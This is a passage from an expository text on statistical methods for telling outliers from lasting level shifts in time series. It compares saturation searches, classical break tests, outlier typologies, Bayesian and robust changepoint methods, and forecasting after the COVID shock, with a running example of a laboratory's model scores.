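Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Normal variable falls below x. With c = 2.58, the formula gives 60% for a 4σ shift and 12% for a 2σ shift, which agrees well with the 59–63% and 12–16% that Castle and colleagues found for one-pass searches. The length of the record and the date of the shift do not appear in the formula because the method compares only neighbouring observations. The formula understates what a full search can do because it ignores the deletion of weak steps.

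### Comparison with the Andrews and Bai–Perron tests

Economists had tests for shifts at unknown dates long before SIS. The Andrews test, from 1993, looks for a single break. It calculates a t-statistic for a shift at each date in the central part of the record, usually leaving out the first and last 15%, and takes the largest. Because the test searches many dates, the largest t-statistic has to exceed about 3.5 to be significant at the 1% level, instead of the 2.58 needed for a date chosen in advance.

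The Andrews test is much better than SIS at detecting a single shift in the middle of a record. It compares long averages from the outset, so a 2σ shift halfway through 100 observations gives an average t-statistic of about 10. One-pass SIS has a 12% chance of finding that shift. A full multi-path search narrows the gap, since it would place the shift within three dates of its true position about nine times out of ten. In 2023 Nielsen and Qian described the power of SIS in this situation as trivial, meaning no better than its false-alarm rate. In the published version, they say only that its power stays below 100%, which is consistent with their formula.

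Late shifts are another matter. Nielsen and Qian simulated series of 100 observations in which the shift began at observation 90, 95 or 99.

| Start of shift | Size | Andrews test | One-pass SIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 2σ | 89% | 12% |
| 90 | 4σ | 100% | 57% |
| 95 | 2σ | 19% | 12% |
| 95 | 4σ | 52% | 58% |
| 99 | 2σ | 2% | 11% |
| 99 | 4σ | 3% | 58% |

*Share of samples in which each method detected the shift at the 1% level.*

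The Andrews test can still detect a shift at observation 90, which is outside its search range, because the later observations raise the average of everything after observation 85. When only a few observations are at the new level, the average rises too little for the test to detect the shift reliably. When Nielsen and Qian doubled the shift at observation 95 from 4σ to 8σ, the test's success rate fell from 52% to 40%, probably because an unexplained shift of that size inflates the estimate of the noise. One-pass SIS found the 8σ shift almost every time.

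The length of the record matters too. By Nielsen and Qian's calculations, one-pass SIS is the better choice for a shift 95% of the way through a record if the record has no more than about 66 observations. For a shift 99% of the way through, that limit rises to about 1,650. SIS therefore suits a laboratory that has a few dozen scores and suspects a recent change.

SIS also has an advantage when two breaks are close together. Suppose a series jumps sharply, stays there for a few periods and then falls back to a level slightly different from the old one. The disturbance is too short to affect long averages much, and the lasting change may be too small for the Andrews test to detect. SIS can detect both jumps, and the analyst can then test whether the levels before and after the disturbance differ, without searching for a date. The one-pass method's chance of finding both jumps is roughly the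 product of its chances of finding each one, so it is close to 100% for jumps of 8σ but only about 36% for jumps of 4σ. Nielsen and Qian cite UK real wages, whose annual growth rose from 0.8% before the Second World War to 1.7% after it, with a large disturbance in between.

The Bai–Perron procedure, published in 1998, extends the Andrews approach to several breaks and estimates their number and dates. It requires a minimum distance between breaks and from either end of the record, often 5% of the observations. Nielsen and Qian did not simulate the procedure, but they argue that it shares the strengths and weaknesses of the Andrews test. They expect it to be reliable when shifts are well separated and weak when they are numerous or close together. Neither Andrews nor Bai–Perron requires the analyst to know the distribution of the noise, which gives both an advantage over SIS when the noise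 has fat tails. However, SIS theory covers explanatory variables that wander without returning to a fixed average, unlike the theory behind the two older methods.

### UK productivity after 2000

Nielsen and Qian applied the one-pass method to quarterly UK output per hour worked from 1980 to the third quarter of 2021. They modelled its growth rate, so a location shift in that series is a change in the slope of productivity itself. Productivity growth had slowed visibly after the 2008 financial crisis, but the usual checks barely detected it. A model with constant average growth of 0.39% a quarter up to the end of 2019 passed tests for Normal noise and for dependence between successive residuals. The Andrews test gave a borderline result and placed the possible break in 2004.

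Nielsen and Qian estimated the model on data up to the end of 1999 and then tested a step at each of the 87 later quarters. Of the six steps they kept, three described the sharp swings of the Covid pandemic in 2020 and 2021, two described a jump and a reversal in early 2000, and one marked a fall in the third quarter of 2008. Estimated average growth was 0.56% a quarter before 2000 (about 2.2% a year), 0.37% from then until 2008 (about 1.5% a year), and 0.04% from then until 2020 (about 0.2% a year).

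Nielsen and Qian set the cut-off for t-statistics at 2.576 and say that they kept the six most significant steps, but their final model does not match their own figures. It omits a step in the first quarter of 2016 that passed with 2.65 and includes one in the first quarter of 2000 that narrowly failed with 2.53, and they do not explain why. They also found that the one-pass method handled the financial crisis poorly, keeping only one step for 2008. A multi-path search kept two offsetting steps there, with larger t-statistics, and otherwise produced a similar model.

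The evidence is stronger for the sudden movements than for each lasting slowdown. In 2000, average quarterly growth fell by 0.19 percentage points, while the noise had a standard deviation of 0.68 points. Comparing the 80 quarters before the change with the 33 after it gives a t-statistic of only about 1.3. In the final model, the step for 2008 has a t-statistic of about 2.2, which is significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level that Nielsen and Qian used for the search. The total decline from before 2000 to after 2008 is much clearer, with a t-statistic of about 4. The data support a lasting slowdown, but they do not show whether it came in two stages or when it began.

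## Which other patterns and methods compete with the simple outlier and step?

To tell an outlier from a shift, an analyst has to include both impulse and step indicators in the search, because a search with only impulses will represent every event as a set of outliers, and one with only steps will represent it as a set of shifts.

### Running the two searches together

Super saturation includes both an impulse indicator and a step indicator for every date, except that one step is left out because it would equal 1 throughout and duplicate the average level. The laboratory's 40 scores therefore give 79 candidates, 40 impulses and 39 steps. At the 1% significance level, the search should keep about 0.8 false indicators on average, compared with 0.4 for impulses alone. An analyst can bring this back to about 0.4 by halving the significance level.

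An impulse indicator is the difference between two neighbouring step indicators, so least squares cannot estimate all three in the same block. Marczak and Proietti (2014), in *Outlier Detection in Structural Time Series Models*, note that a block search can avoid this if it divides the indicators appropriately.

Either kind can describe any of these events, but one usually needs fewer coefficients.

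| Event | Impulses needed | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier in mid-record | 1 | 2 |
| Temporary shift lasting two scores | 2 | 2 |
| Temporary shift lasting eight scores | 8 | 2 |
| Lasting shift, with eight scores so far | 8 | 1 |

The shorter description indicates which kind of event it was. The Bayesian information criterion is a common rule for choosing between descriptions that balances fit against length. If σ is known, the criterion is the sum of squared residuals divided by σ², plus a penalty of ln T for each coefficient, where T is the number of scores. The preferred model is the one with the lowest total. With 40 scores, the penalty is about 3.7 per coefficient.

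If the last eight scores are at a new level, eight impulses fit them exactly. This lowers the first part of the total by about 7 compared with a single step, but the seven extra coefficients add about 26, so the step has a much lower total. The totals are closer for an outlier. Two steps usually fit only slightly better than one impulse, and the extra coefficient adds 3.7. But about 5% of the time, noise alone would improve the fit enough to offset this, and the selected model would then show an outlier followed by a small lasting shift. For a temporary shift of two scores, two impulses and two steps use the same number of coefficients.

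### Series with a trend and seasons

Most tests of saturation use series that are flat apart from noise and shifts. Marczak and Proietti simulated 144 months of data in which the trend and the seasonal pattern both drifted at random, then added an outlier or a lasting shift in the middle. They set the significance level at 1/T (here 1/144, or about 0.7%). They measured the size of each event in standard deviations of the one-month-ahead prediction error, which includes both drift and noise.

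| Size of event | Outlier found by IIS | Shift found by SIS without deletion | Shift found by SIS, deleting one step at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 14% | 71% |
| 4 | 85% | 61% | 87% |
| 7 | 99.9% | 89% | 91% |
| 14 | 98% | 94% | 94% |

The searches in the table kept at most 0.1% of the irrelevant indicators, well below the nominal rate. A likely reason is that Marczak and Proietti estimated the amount of drift and noise before adding any indicators, so the event inflated those estimates and made the tests stricter. They did this to keep the computation manageable. When they re-estimated the model with each block of indicators, IIS still found 96% of the size-7 outliers, but SIS became very inaccurate. Detection also depended on the event's position: IIS found only about 43% of size-7 outliers that lay 5% of the way from either end of the record.

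Marczak and Proietti also tested each search on the kind of event the other is designed to find. For a size-7 outlier 40% of the way through the record, IIS kept the right impulse in 99% of samples, while SIS with deletion kept 70% of the right steps. When the outlier was at the midpoint, where the search splits the record, SIS kept only 4% of them. For temporary shifts lasting a tenth of the record, the impulses IIS kept never covered more than 10% of the shifted period on average, while SIS with deletion kept 87% to 98% of the right steps. Part of this gap comes from the scoring. IIS often kept negative impulses just before and after a temporary rise, and the scoring counted these as false even though they describe the same rise by marking the lower values around it.

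When Marczak and Proietti turned to monthly industrial production in five European countries from 1991 to early 2014, the choice of indicator changed the conclusion. For France, IIS kept nine negative impulses between November 2008 and July 2009, a positive one in May 2011 and a negative one in June 2011. SIS kept three steps: a fall in November 2008, a rise in May 2011 and a fall the month after. The impulses represent the 2008 recession as a temporary dip, whereas the step represents it as a permanent loss of output. The models with steps fitted better on most measures, including the information criteria. Marczak and Proietti did not run the two searches together. A joint search might have described the French data with one step for the recession and one or two impulses for 2011.

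For Spain and Italy, some of the SIS searches kept a rise every August and a fall every September from 2009 to 2013. Ten shifts are a clumsy way to describe what was probably one event, a change in how much production usually falls in August. The searches had no indicator for a change in the seasonal pattern, so they approximated the change with steps.

### False shifts from the wrong base model

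Every indicator measures a departure from a base model, the part of the equation that the search always keeps. If the base model omits a feature of the series, the search will select indicators that approximate that feature.

The developers of a rival forecasting program ran the *gets* package on 36 observations with a rising trend and a seasonal pattern that changed about halfway through. They searched for steps using the package's default base model, which contains only a constant level. The search returned several shifts. One coincided with the real change, and the others only approximated the trend. When the package's developers added a straight-line trend to the base model and searched for impulses instead, the search kept impulses from the 19th observation onwards, where the seasonal pattern had changed. They also found the change by modelling the growth of the series rather than its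 level.

The laboratory could make this mistake if it searched its raw scores instead of their distances from the trend. If scores rise by one point per model, 40 scores form a steady ramp with noise of 2 points. A statistical model with a constant level and four steps would fit the ramp as five flat stretches, each eight scores long and 8 points above the last. Each step would have a t-statistic of about 5, so the laboratory would report four breakthroughs even though growth never changed. Evenly spaced steps in the same direction would be a warning, as would residuals that rise within every stretch.

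A base model can also be too flexible. If it lets the level drift freely from one observation to the next, the drift can account for a lasting shift as one large movement, leaving nothing for a step to explain. A change therefore counts as a shift only relative to some account of how the series normally behaves, which the analyst has to specify before the search begins.

### Slope changes and designed shapes

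Step indicators also approximate a bend in the trend with a staircase. A trend indicator describes the bend with one coefficient. The indicator equals 0 up to a given date and then 1, 2, 3 and so on, so its coefficient measures the change in growth per period. Trend-indicator saturation includes one such indicator for every possible date.

The evidence for a slope change is weak at first but builds quickly. If growth in the laboratory's scores picked up by one point per model, the correct trend indicator would have an average t-statistic of only about 2.3 with the last four of 40 scores on the new path, and about 5.0 with the last eight. Neighbouring trend indicators are even more alike than neighbouring steps, so the start of a slope change is harder to date than a shift in level.

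Alternatively, the analyst can model the change from each observation to the next, as Nielsen and Qian did with UK productivity. A slope change in the original series then becomes a location shift, a location shift becomes a single outlier, and an outlier becomes two neighbouring outliers of opposite sign. To interpret a reported outlier, readers therefore need to know whether the analyst modelled levels or changes. Taking differences also adds noise, because each change contains the noise from two observations.

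Some events have a known shape other than a step or a bend. After a large volcanic eruption, temperatures fall sharply and then recover over several years. An analyst can design an indicator with that shape and include one copy for each possible starting year in a temperature record. The analyst can then search for eruptions without knowing when they happened, and each eruption needs only one coefficient.

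A designed indicator gains power by combining evidence from several dates. If the drop is 4σ and 70% of the remaining effect survives each year, the correct indicator has an average t-statistic of about 5.6, compared with 4 for an impulse in the first year. But the shape has to be right. If the event were a one-year outlier of 4σ, the same indicator would average only about 2.9, because it would include a recovery period that did not exist. Climate scientists can take the shape from the physics of eruptions, but a laboratory that chose a shape to match surprising scores it had already seen would be fitting the noise.

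### The four classical outlier types

Statisticians had classified outliers and shifts by shape long before indicator saturation. In *Joint Estimation of Model Parameters and Outlier Effects in Time Series*, Chen and Liu (1993) use four types that earlier authors, including Fox (1972), had discussed. They call all four "outliers", although one, the *level shift*, is a location shift.

An *additive outlier* changes only one observation, as a marking error would. A *temporary change* is a jump that fades by a constant proportion each period. Chen and Liu suggest that 70% of the effect should remain from one period to the next. An additive outlier is the limiting case in which none of the effect remains, and a level shift is the one in which all of it does.

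An *innovational outlier* is an unusually large shock that affects later values in the same way as any ordinary shock, so its path depends on the model. The effect dies away if the series tends to return to its average, but changes the level for good if shocks to the series have permanent effects.

The noise in the laboratory's scores has been independent so far, so additive and innovational outliers look identical. They differ if part of each deviation carries over to the next score, perhaps because each model starts from the previous one.

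| Type | Distance from trend over four scores | Error in predicting each score from the last |
|---|---|---|
| Additive outlier | 8, 0, 0, 0 | 8, −4, 0, 0 |
| Innovational outlier | 8, 4, 2, 1 | 8, 0, 0, 0 |
| Temporary change | 8, 5.6, 3.9, 2.7 | 8, 1.6, 1.1, 0.8 |
| Level shift | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8, 4, 4, 4 |

*Effects in points, without noise, if half of each deviation carries over to the next score.*

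Chen and Liu's procedure distinguishes the types by these prediction errors. With noise of 2 points, some of the differences are hard to see. For example, a temporary change and an innovational outlier never differ by more than 1.6 points in the last column. If the carry-over were 70%, their paths would be the same.

The procedure has three stages:

1. Fit a model without outliers and compute its prediction errors. For every date and each of the four types, estimate the effect and divide it by its standard error. If the largest result exceeds a cut-off, record that date and type, subtract the effect and look for another. When there are no more, refit the model to the adjusted series and search again, until a search finds nothing new.
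2. Estimate all the recorded effects together, dropping the weakest until every one passes the cut-off. Then refit the model to the adjusted series, and alternate between the two until the estimate of the noise settles.
3. Return to the original series with the improved model and repeat the search for dates and types.

The second stage is needed because effects estimated one at a time can be badly wrong when two events are close together. Chen and Liu also estimate the noise with methods that a few extreme values cannot distort, such as leaving out the observation under test. They recommend a cut-off of about 3 for series of 100 to 200 observations, and between 2.5 and 2.9 for shorter ones.

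They tested the procedure on artificial series of 100 observations with one event at observation 40. The following results are for series in which 60% of each deviation carried over. A detection counts only if the procedure got both the date and the type right.

| Size of event | Additive outlier | Innovational outlier | Temporary change | Level shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 64% | 49% | 49% | 22% |
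| 4σ | 93% | 83% | 83% | 62% |
| 5σ | 99% | 97% | 98% | 89% |

*Simulations by Chen and Liu with a cut-off of 3.*

The level shift did worst, which is surprising for an event that affects 61 observations. If the analyst knew the date and the model's true coefficients, a 3σ shift would have an average t-statistic of about 6. But the procedure starts by fitting a model without a shift, and in such a model a shift can look like strong dependence on the previous observation. This is probably why the procedure did better in series whose shocks already had lasting effects, where it correctly identified 92% of the 4σ level shifts. Saturation is less prone to this problem because it estimates the model with many indicators already included.

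Official seasonal-adjustment programs use a similar one-at-a-time search. Marczak and Proietti compared several of them with saturation on the industrial production data. The results were close for Germany and the UK but far apart for Spain, where three programs found only a level shift in December 2008. SIS without deletion kept 13 steps, and SIS with deletion kept one, in October 2008. None of these results could be checked, because the right answer was not known.

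Chen and Liu's outlier types do not solve the problem of fat tails. When Chen and Liu used exponentially distributed noise, their procedure found the extreme values but could not distinguish outliers from ordinary noise.

### Giving each reading a probability

The searches described so far either keep an indicator or drop it. Bayesian methods instead give each explanation of the data a probability. They start with a prior probability, chosen before seeing the data, and raise or lower it according to how well that explanation predicted the results.

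In 1971, Harrison and Stevens described a forecasting system of this kind, with explicit models for changes in trend, changes in slope and one-off disturbances. Later writers called such systems multi-process models. Before each observation, each model gives a forecast with its own margin of error. When the observation arrives, the system multiplies each model's probability by how likely the observation was under that model, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

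For example, say the laboratory considers an outlier and a location shift equally likely after the 8-point surprise. As before, an outlier implies that the next score will be on the old trend, give or take 2 points, and a shift implies that it will be 8 points above the trend, give or take 2.8. If the next score is 7 points above the trend, the odds become about 300 to 1 in favour of a shift. If it is 3 points above, the probability of an outlier rises only to 69%. The laboratory can keep both explanations and weight its next forecast by their probabilities, whereas with a significance test it would have to choose one.

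The drawback is that the number of possible histories grows quickly. With four readings of each observation, there are 16 after two observations and more than a million after ten, so practical systems have to merge or discard most of them. The analyst also has to say in advance how common each kind of event is and how large it tends to be.

*Bayesian Indicator-Saturated Regression* (Konrad, Vashold and Crespo Cuaresma, 2026) applies the same reasoning to a complete set of step indicators. Each step has a switch that sets its coefficient to exactly zero when off. When the switch is on, the coefficient comes from a prior distribution that gives almost no weight to tiny shifts but allows very large ones. A program draws many combinations of switches and coefficients, favouring those that fit the data and the priors. The probability of a shift at a given date is the share of draws in which that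 date's switch is on. By default, the method reports a shift when this probability exceeds 50%.

Each observation also has its own outlier switch. The noise is Normal for most observations, but when the switch is on, the noise comes from a fat-tailed distribution and the program gives that observation less weight. One extreme score can therefore raise the probability of an outlier without also creating a shift. Analysts who use conventional saturation often remove outliers in a separate search before they look for steps. Konrad and colleagues estimate outliers and steps together, so uncertainty about one carries over into the other.

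The unusual prior for the size of a shift is meant to control false detections. With an ordinary prior, which allows shifts close to zero, evidence against a non-existent shift builds up slowly, and a record 100 times as long strengthens it only about tenfold. Konrad and colleagues show that under their prior this evidence builds up almost exponentially, but the prior also makes the method less likely to report small shifts. In their simulations, they set it so that only 1% of shifts would be smaller than one σ.

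They can also handle uncertain dates. If the probability of a shift is 40% at one date and 35% at the next, neither passes the 50% threshold. The method can add up the evidence over a window of two or three dates and report that a shift happened somewhere within it. The threshold rises to 67% for two dates and 83% for three, because a vague answer is less useful and a wide window is more likely to contain a shift by chance. In this example, if the draws never place a shift at both dates, the two-date window has a probability of 75% and passes.

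Konrad and colleagues compared their Bayesian method with a conventional step search at the 1% level, using simulated sets of ten series with 30 observations each. When four of the ten series had one shift each, the two methods performed about equally well, with the Bayesian method missing slightly more shifts but making fewer false detections. When eight series had shifts, and four of those had two, the conventional search became much less accurate, even for shifts larger than 3σ, while the Bayesian method remained accurate. A laboratory looking for one rare change in a quiet series would therefore gain little accuracy from switching, though it would gain the probabilities that the Bayesian method provides.

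Those probabilities depend on the prior. By default, every step has a 50% chance of being real before any data are considered. With 27 candidate dates in a series of 30 observations, this implies 13 or 14 expected shifts. The strict prior on the size of shifts offsets some of this effect, and the results changed little in one application when Konrad and colleagues estimated how common shifts were from the data. But the default can still matter for a single borderline date. If the data favour a shift by 20 to 1, a 50% prior gives a 95% probability of a shift. A laboratory that expected lasting shifts at only one date in 50 would get 29% from the same data.

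### Limiting the influence of one extreme value

Changepoint methods divide a record into segments and give each segment its own level. Many choose the division that minimizes the sum of losses and penalties. Each observation adds a loss that depends on its distance from its segment's level, and each extra segment adds a fixed penalty, β. A higher β produces fewer changes. Like the Bai–Perron procedure, these methods can estimate several changes at once.

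The methods usually measure loss by squared distance, which makes them vulnerable to outliers. An extreme enough observation adds so much to the loss that the methods put it in a segment of its own, with one change before it and another after it. Fearnhead and Rigaill (2016), in *Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers*, illustrate this with readings from a probe lowered into a borehole. The readings jump when the probe passes from one kind of rock to another, but the probe also malfunctions occasionally and briefly records very low values. Methods using the squared loss could not distinguish the malfunctions from the changes in rock. Most earlier analyses had avoided the problem by using data with the outliers removed.

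Fearnhead and Rigaill recommend a loss that stops growing at a certain distance, K:

loss = the smaller of (y − θ)² and K²

Here y is the observation and θ is the level of its segment. Once y is more than K away from θ, the loss stops growing. Huber's loss, a popular compromise, grows linearly beyond K, but Fearnhead and Rigaill prove that with any loss that keeps growing, a sufficiently extreme value will get its own segment.

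The next table shows the three losses for the laboratory's scores, with K set to 6 points (3σ) and a penalty of 80 per change. Isolating an outlier in the middle of the record requires two extra changes, which add 160 to the total penalty.

| Distance of outlier from trend | Squared loss | Huber's loss | Capped loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 64 | 60 | 36 |
| 20 points | 400 | 204 | 36 |
| 50 points | 2,500 | 564 | 36 |

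An 8-point outlier stays in its segment under all three losses. At 20 points, putting the score in its own segment gives a lower total under both the squared loss and Huber's loss, so the method would report two changes of level where there were none. Under the capped loss, the outlier stays in its segment however large it is.

A run of extreme scores can still count as a change, but only if the scores are close together. If they are widely scattered, no single level lies within K of all of them, and adding a new segment improves the fit little. Fearnhead and Rigaill contrast this with older robust tests, which measure only how badly a constant level fits, so a cluster of unrelated outliers can trigger them even when no single new level would fit the cluster.

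The method needs few assumptions about the noise, which can even have infinite variance. Fearnhead and Rigaill prove that, in long records with a fixed number of changes, the method finds the right number with near certainty and dates them accurately if the penalty grows at a suitable rate. They assume independent noise around constant levels, so the laboratory would have to remove the trend first, and a poor estimate of the trend could create false changes here too. The theory does not provide an exact penalty for a record of 40 scores or a direct equivalent of the gauge.

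The algorithm can process observations as they arrive. *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM statistics* (2021) adds the same capped loss to a faster method for continuous monitoring. But the capped version lacks that method's limit on the expected number of candidate dates it must track, so it is less certain to stay fast.

The protection against outliers also delays detection. Fearnhead and Rigaill show that every segment must contain more than β/K² observations. With the laboratory's settings that is 80/36, or about 2.2, so a new level needs at least three scores. The method will treat a shift that lasts for only two scores as a pair of outliers, and it may miss shifts that last slightly longer. A bigger jump does not shorten the wait, because the cap limits each score's contribution to the evidence for a change to 36. Even if the small model had scored 50 points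 above the trend, the laboratory would need two more scores at the new level before the method could report a shift.

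## What can be concluded when the surprise is the latest observation?

An impulse indicator for the latest observation is the same variable as a step indicator for a shift that begins there. The table gives the values of four indicators that start at the laboratory's latest score, its fortieth. Scores 41 and 42 do not exist yet.

| Explanation | Score 38 | Score 39 | Score 40 | Score 41 | Score 42 |
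|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporary change, 70% remaining | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| Location shift | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Slope change | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The four rows are identical up to score 40, so a regression on the 40 scores gives the same coefficient, residuals, t-statistic and information criteria whichever indicator the analyst enters. If the analyst enters two of them together, least squares cannot separate their effects, and the program has to drop one for reasons unrelated to the data. A stricter significance level or more earlier scores would not help, because the indicators do not differ at any earlier date.

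The coding of the steps makes no difference. If each step equals 1 before the shift and 0 from then on, the step for a shift at the last score is 1 minus the impulse for that score. In a model that also estimates an average level, the step and the impulse give the same fit, and their coefficients differ only in sign.

Nielsen and Qian point out that forecasters especially need to find shifts near the end of a record, where SIS does better than the Andrews test. But a step at the very last date shows only that the last observation is unusual, which an impulse there would also show.

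In *Forecasting time series with outliers*, Chen and Liu (1993) applied their four outlier types to forecasting and found the same limit: near the end of a series, statistical procedures may not have enough information to determine an outlier's type. They recommend estimating the model and the outlier effects together over the whole record, then searching the last few observations again with a lower cut-off. This catches more late outliers but also produces more false alarms, and it does not identify the outliers' type. They suggest that the difficulty may justify combining statistical forecasts with judgment.

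A late outlier also harms forecasts more than an early one. *The effect of additive outliers on the forecasts from ARIMA models* (Ledolter, 1989) examines what happens when a forecaster ignores an additive outlier, which changes only one observation. The outlier biases the model's estimated coefficients and carries over into the forecast. Ledolter found that the total increase in forecast error was small unless the outlier was close to the forecast origin (the latest observation). For example, if half of each deviation carries over to the next score, a forecaster who ignores an 8-point outlier in the latest score will predict the next one 4 points too high. If the outlier came one score earlier, the forecast would not use it, and only the small bias in the coefficients would remain.

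### What Eurostat advised in March 2020

Official statisticians faced this problem in many series at once when the first Covid lockdowns began. They publish seasonally adjusted figures, which have the regular calendar pattern removed. They have to set extreme values aside before they estimate that pattern, or the program may treat part of a crisis as a new seasonal pattern.

Eurostat's *ESS guidelines on seasonal adjustment* (2015), written for the European Union's statistical offices, warns that statisticians cannot tell whether an extreme final value is an additive outlier, a temporary change or a level shift. A major economic change therefore first appears as an additive outlier, and statisticians need more observations before they can reclassify it. A similar problem occurs at the start of a series, where a level shift at the second observation looks the same as an outlier at the first.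 For extreme final values, Eurostat recommends combining statistical tests with economic information, accepts fully automatic detection as second best, and advises against leaving the values unmodelled.

Not knowing whether the latest value is an outlier or a lasting shift matters less for seasonal adjustment than for forecasting. Seasonally adjusted figures include both the trend and the irregular movements around it, so an extreme value appears in them in full under either label, but the label does affect the estimated trend. If a statistician labels a real shift as an outlier, the estimated trend will leave it out and may show a turning point in the wrong place or none at all.

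On 26 March 2020, Eurostat applied these rules to the pandemic in its *Guidance on time series treatment in the context of the COVID-19 crisis*. Statisticians were to forecast each series from pre-crisis data, monitor the gap between the forecast and the actual figure, and then model the crisis observation, usually March or the first quarter, as at least an additive outlier. From the next period onwards, they were to compare models that treated that observation as an additive outlier, a temporary change or a level shift, and revise the type if necessary.

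Eurostat pointed out that treating an observation as an additive outlier implicitly assumes that the trend is unaffected, and it allowed statisticians who expected an effect on the trend to enter a level shift immediately. It also warned that the final shape of the effect might fit none of the standard types, since the second quarter could be worse than the first. It told statistical offices to let users know that later revisions might be large, and suggested that they consider switching from quarterly to monthly data, which might reveal a turning point sooner.

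In this case, statisticians knew what had caused the surprise and almost exactly when it began, but they could not tell from the latest figure how long the effect would last. Starting with an additive outlier gave them a consistent way to proceed until more data arrived, but was not evidence that the effect would be brief.

### Norwegian consumption after the pandemic

In *Getting Back on Track* (Statistics Norway, 2024), Boug, Hungnes and Kurita tested which assumption would have given the best forecasts once the pandemic was ending. They modelled quarterly household consumption, income and wealth in Norway from 1983. Consumption fell by almost 20% in the first half of 2020, had recovered by the end of 2021, and dropped sharply again with the Omicron variant in early 2022. They treated the nine quarters from the start of 2020 to the first quarter of 2022 as extreme and compared three ways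 of handling them.

The additive correction replaces the extreme consumption figures with the model's predictions, so forecasts start from where consumption would have been without the pandemic. The innovational correction treats the extreme quarters as shocks that work through the model like any others, so forecasts start from the actual figures. The third model makes no correction.

| Last quarter in the data | Additive correction | Innovational correction | No correction |
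|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2022, still extreme | 5.5% | 6.9% | 5.7% |
| Second quarter of 2022, back to normal | 4.9% | 9.6% | 8.3% |

*Root mean squared errors in forecasts of household consumption up to mid-2024, converted from logarithms to approximate percentages.*

When the last observation was still extreme, the additive correction was barely better than no correction. Its large advantage appeared after one normal quarter. The models predict each quarter from the previous six, so at that point five of the six starting values in the other two versions still came from the pandemic.

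This comparison favours the additive correction because Boug and colleagues chose the extreme quarters with hindsight. They could see that consumption had returned to its earlier path by the second quarter of 2022. A forecaster working one quarter earlier would have had to guess that the latest drop was temporary.

They calculated the benefit of that guess in a simpler model, which predicts each observation only from the previous one. The correction reduces the forecast error if there is one extreme value, it really is an additive outlier, and it is larger than σ. In the laboratory's case, with half of each deviation carrying over, correcting for an 8-point outlier would reduce the typical error in the next forecast from about 4.5 points to 2.2. The correction also removes the bias in the forecasts, so they are right on average.

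The additive correction can lose its advantage if something else has changed. Boug and colleagues simulated series of 100 observations ending in nine outliers, and forecast the next eight observations. In their simpler design, the typical error was 3.4% with the additive correction and 4.1% with the innovational one. They then added a downward push that began before the end of the record, continued into the forecast period and was missing from all the models. The errors became 4.9% with the additive correction and 3.8% with the innovational one. With one observation after the outliers, the additive correction was better again, at 3.0% against 4.9%, even though the models still left out the push.

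### What the next score adds

The laboratory can calculate how much one more observation would help it tell whether the 8-point surprise is an outlier or a shift. Let y₀ be the surprise and y₁ the next score, both measured from the old trend. Assume for now that the laboratory knows the trend and σ, but has no prior view of how large an outlier or a shift would be. Then the surprise alone doesn't change the odds between the two, because an outlier of the right size explains it as well as a shift of the right size.

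The two explanations give different forecasts of the next score, both Normal. As before, y₁ has mean 0 and variance σ² if the surprise was an outlier, and mean y₀ and variance 2σ² if it was a location shift. Dividing the probability density of y₁ under a shift by its density under an outlier gives the odds:

odds of shift against outlier = (1/√2) × exp[y₁²/(2σ²) − (y₁ − y₀)²/(4σ²)]

The formula follows from these assumptions and does not come from a published test. It gives the final odds if the laboratory considered the two explanations equally likely at first. Otherwise, the laboratory multiplies the result by its initial odds.

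| Next score after a surprise of +8 | Odds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 77 to 1 for an outlier |
| +2 | 8 to 1 for an outlier |
| +4 | 1.9 to 1 for a shift |
| +6 | 50 to 1 for a shift |
| +8 | 2,100 to 1 for a shift |

A next score of +4 would be halfway between the two forecasts, but it would slightly favour a location shift over an outlier because the forecast for a shift has a wider spread. The score would be 2 standard deviations from the outlier forecast and 1.4 from the shift forecast. It would also favour a temporary change, with 70% of the effect remaining, over a location shift by about 2.5 to 1.

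One more score would often be enough to tell an outlier from a shift. The chance that it gives odds of at least 20 to 1 for the correct explanation is about 73% if the surprise was an outlier and about 81% if it was a shift.

A smaller surprise takes longer to resolve. If the first score was only 4 points above the trend, a second score 4 points above it gives odds of about 5 to 1 for a shift, and a return to the trend gives odds of about 4 to 1 for an outlier. Whatever the next score is, it cannot give odds of more than about 10 to 1 for an outlier, because the two forecasts overlap too much.

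Ruling out an outlier does not establish a location shift, because the surprise could also be the start of a slope change. In that case, the forecast for the next score is +16, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points. A second score of +8 therefore favours a location shift over a slope change by only about 8 to 1, and a third raises this to about 67 to 1.

### When the trend is uncertain

In practice, the trend has to be estimated, and an error in the estimate changes how far every new score appears to be from the trend. If the estimated trend is 3 points too low, an ordinary score after an outlier will seem 3 points high, which makes the outlier look more like a shift.

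Hendry and Santos give the size of this effect for a regression with one explanatory variable and no constant. Estimating its coefficient multiplies the variance of the forecast error by about

1 + x²/(Tσ_x²)

Here x is the value of the explanatory variable at the forecast date, σ_x² is the average of its squared values in the record, and T is the number of observations. The extra term grows as the forecaster extrapolates further and shrinks as the record gets longer. For a straight-line trend, estimating the level and slope from 40 scores before the surprise adds 11% to the variance of the forecast error for the first score after it, and estimating them from ten adds 61%.

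This extra variance applies to the forecast for an outlier, which depends on the position of the trend. The forecast for a shift depends mainly on the previous score, so most of the trend error cancels out. An uncertain trend therefore weakens the evidence for a shift.

| What the laboratory knows | +8, then +8 | +8, then +4 | +4, then +4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend and σ | 2,100 | 1.9 | 5.2 |
| σ, with the trend estimated from 40 scores | 1,000 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
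| Neither, with both estimated from 40 scores | 390 | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| σ, with the trend estimated from ten scores | 130 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| Neither, with both estimated from ten scores | 34 | 1.1 | 3.0 |

*Odds in favour of a location shift over an outlier, calculated for Normal noise around a straight line, with σ or its estimate equal to 2 points.*

Most of the apparent certainty disappears when the trend and σ have to be estimated from a short record. If both were known, someone who started at 49 to 1 against a shift would end up at about 43 to 1 in favour after two scores of +8. If both were estimated from ten scores, the same person would still consider an outlier somewhat more likely than a shift.

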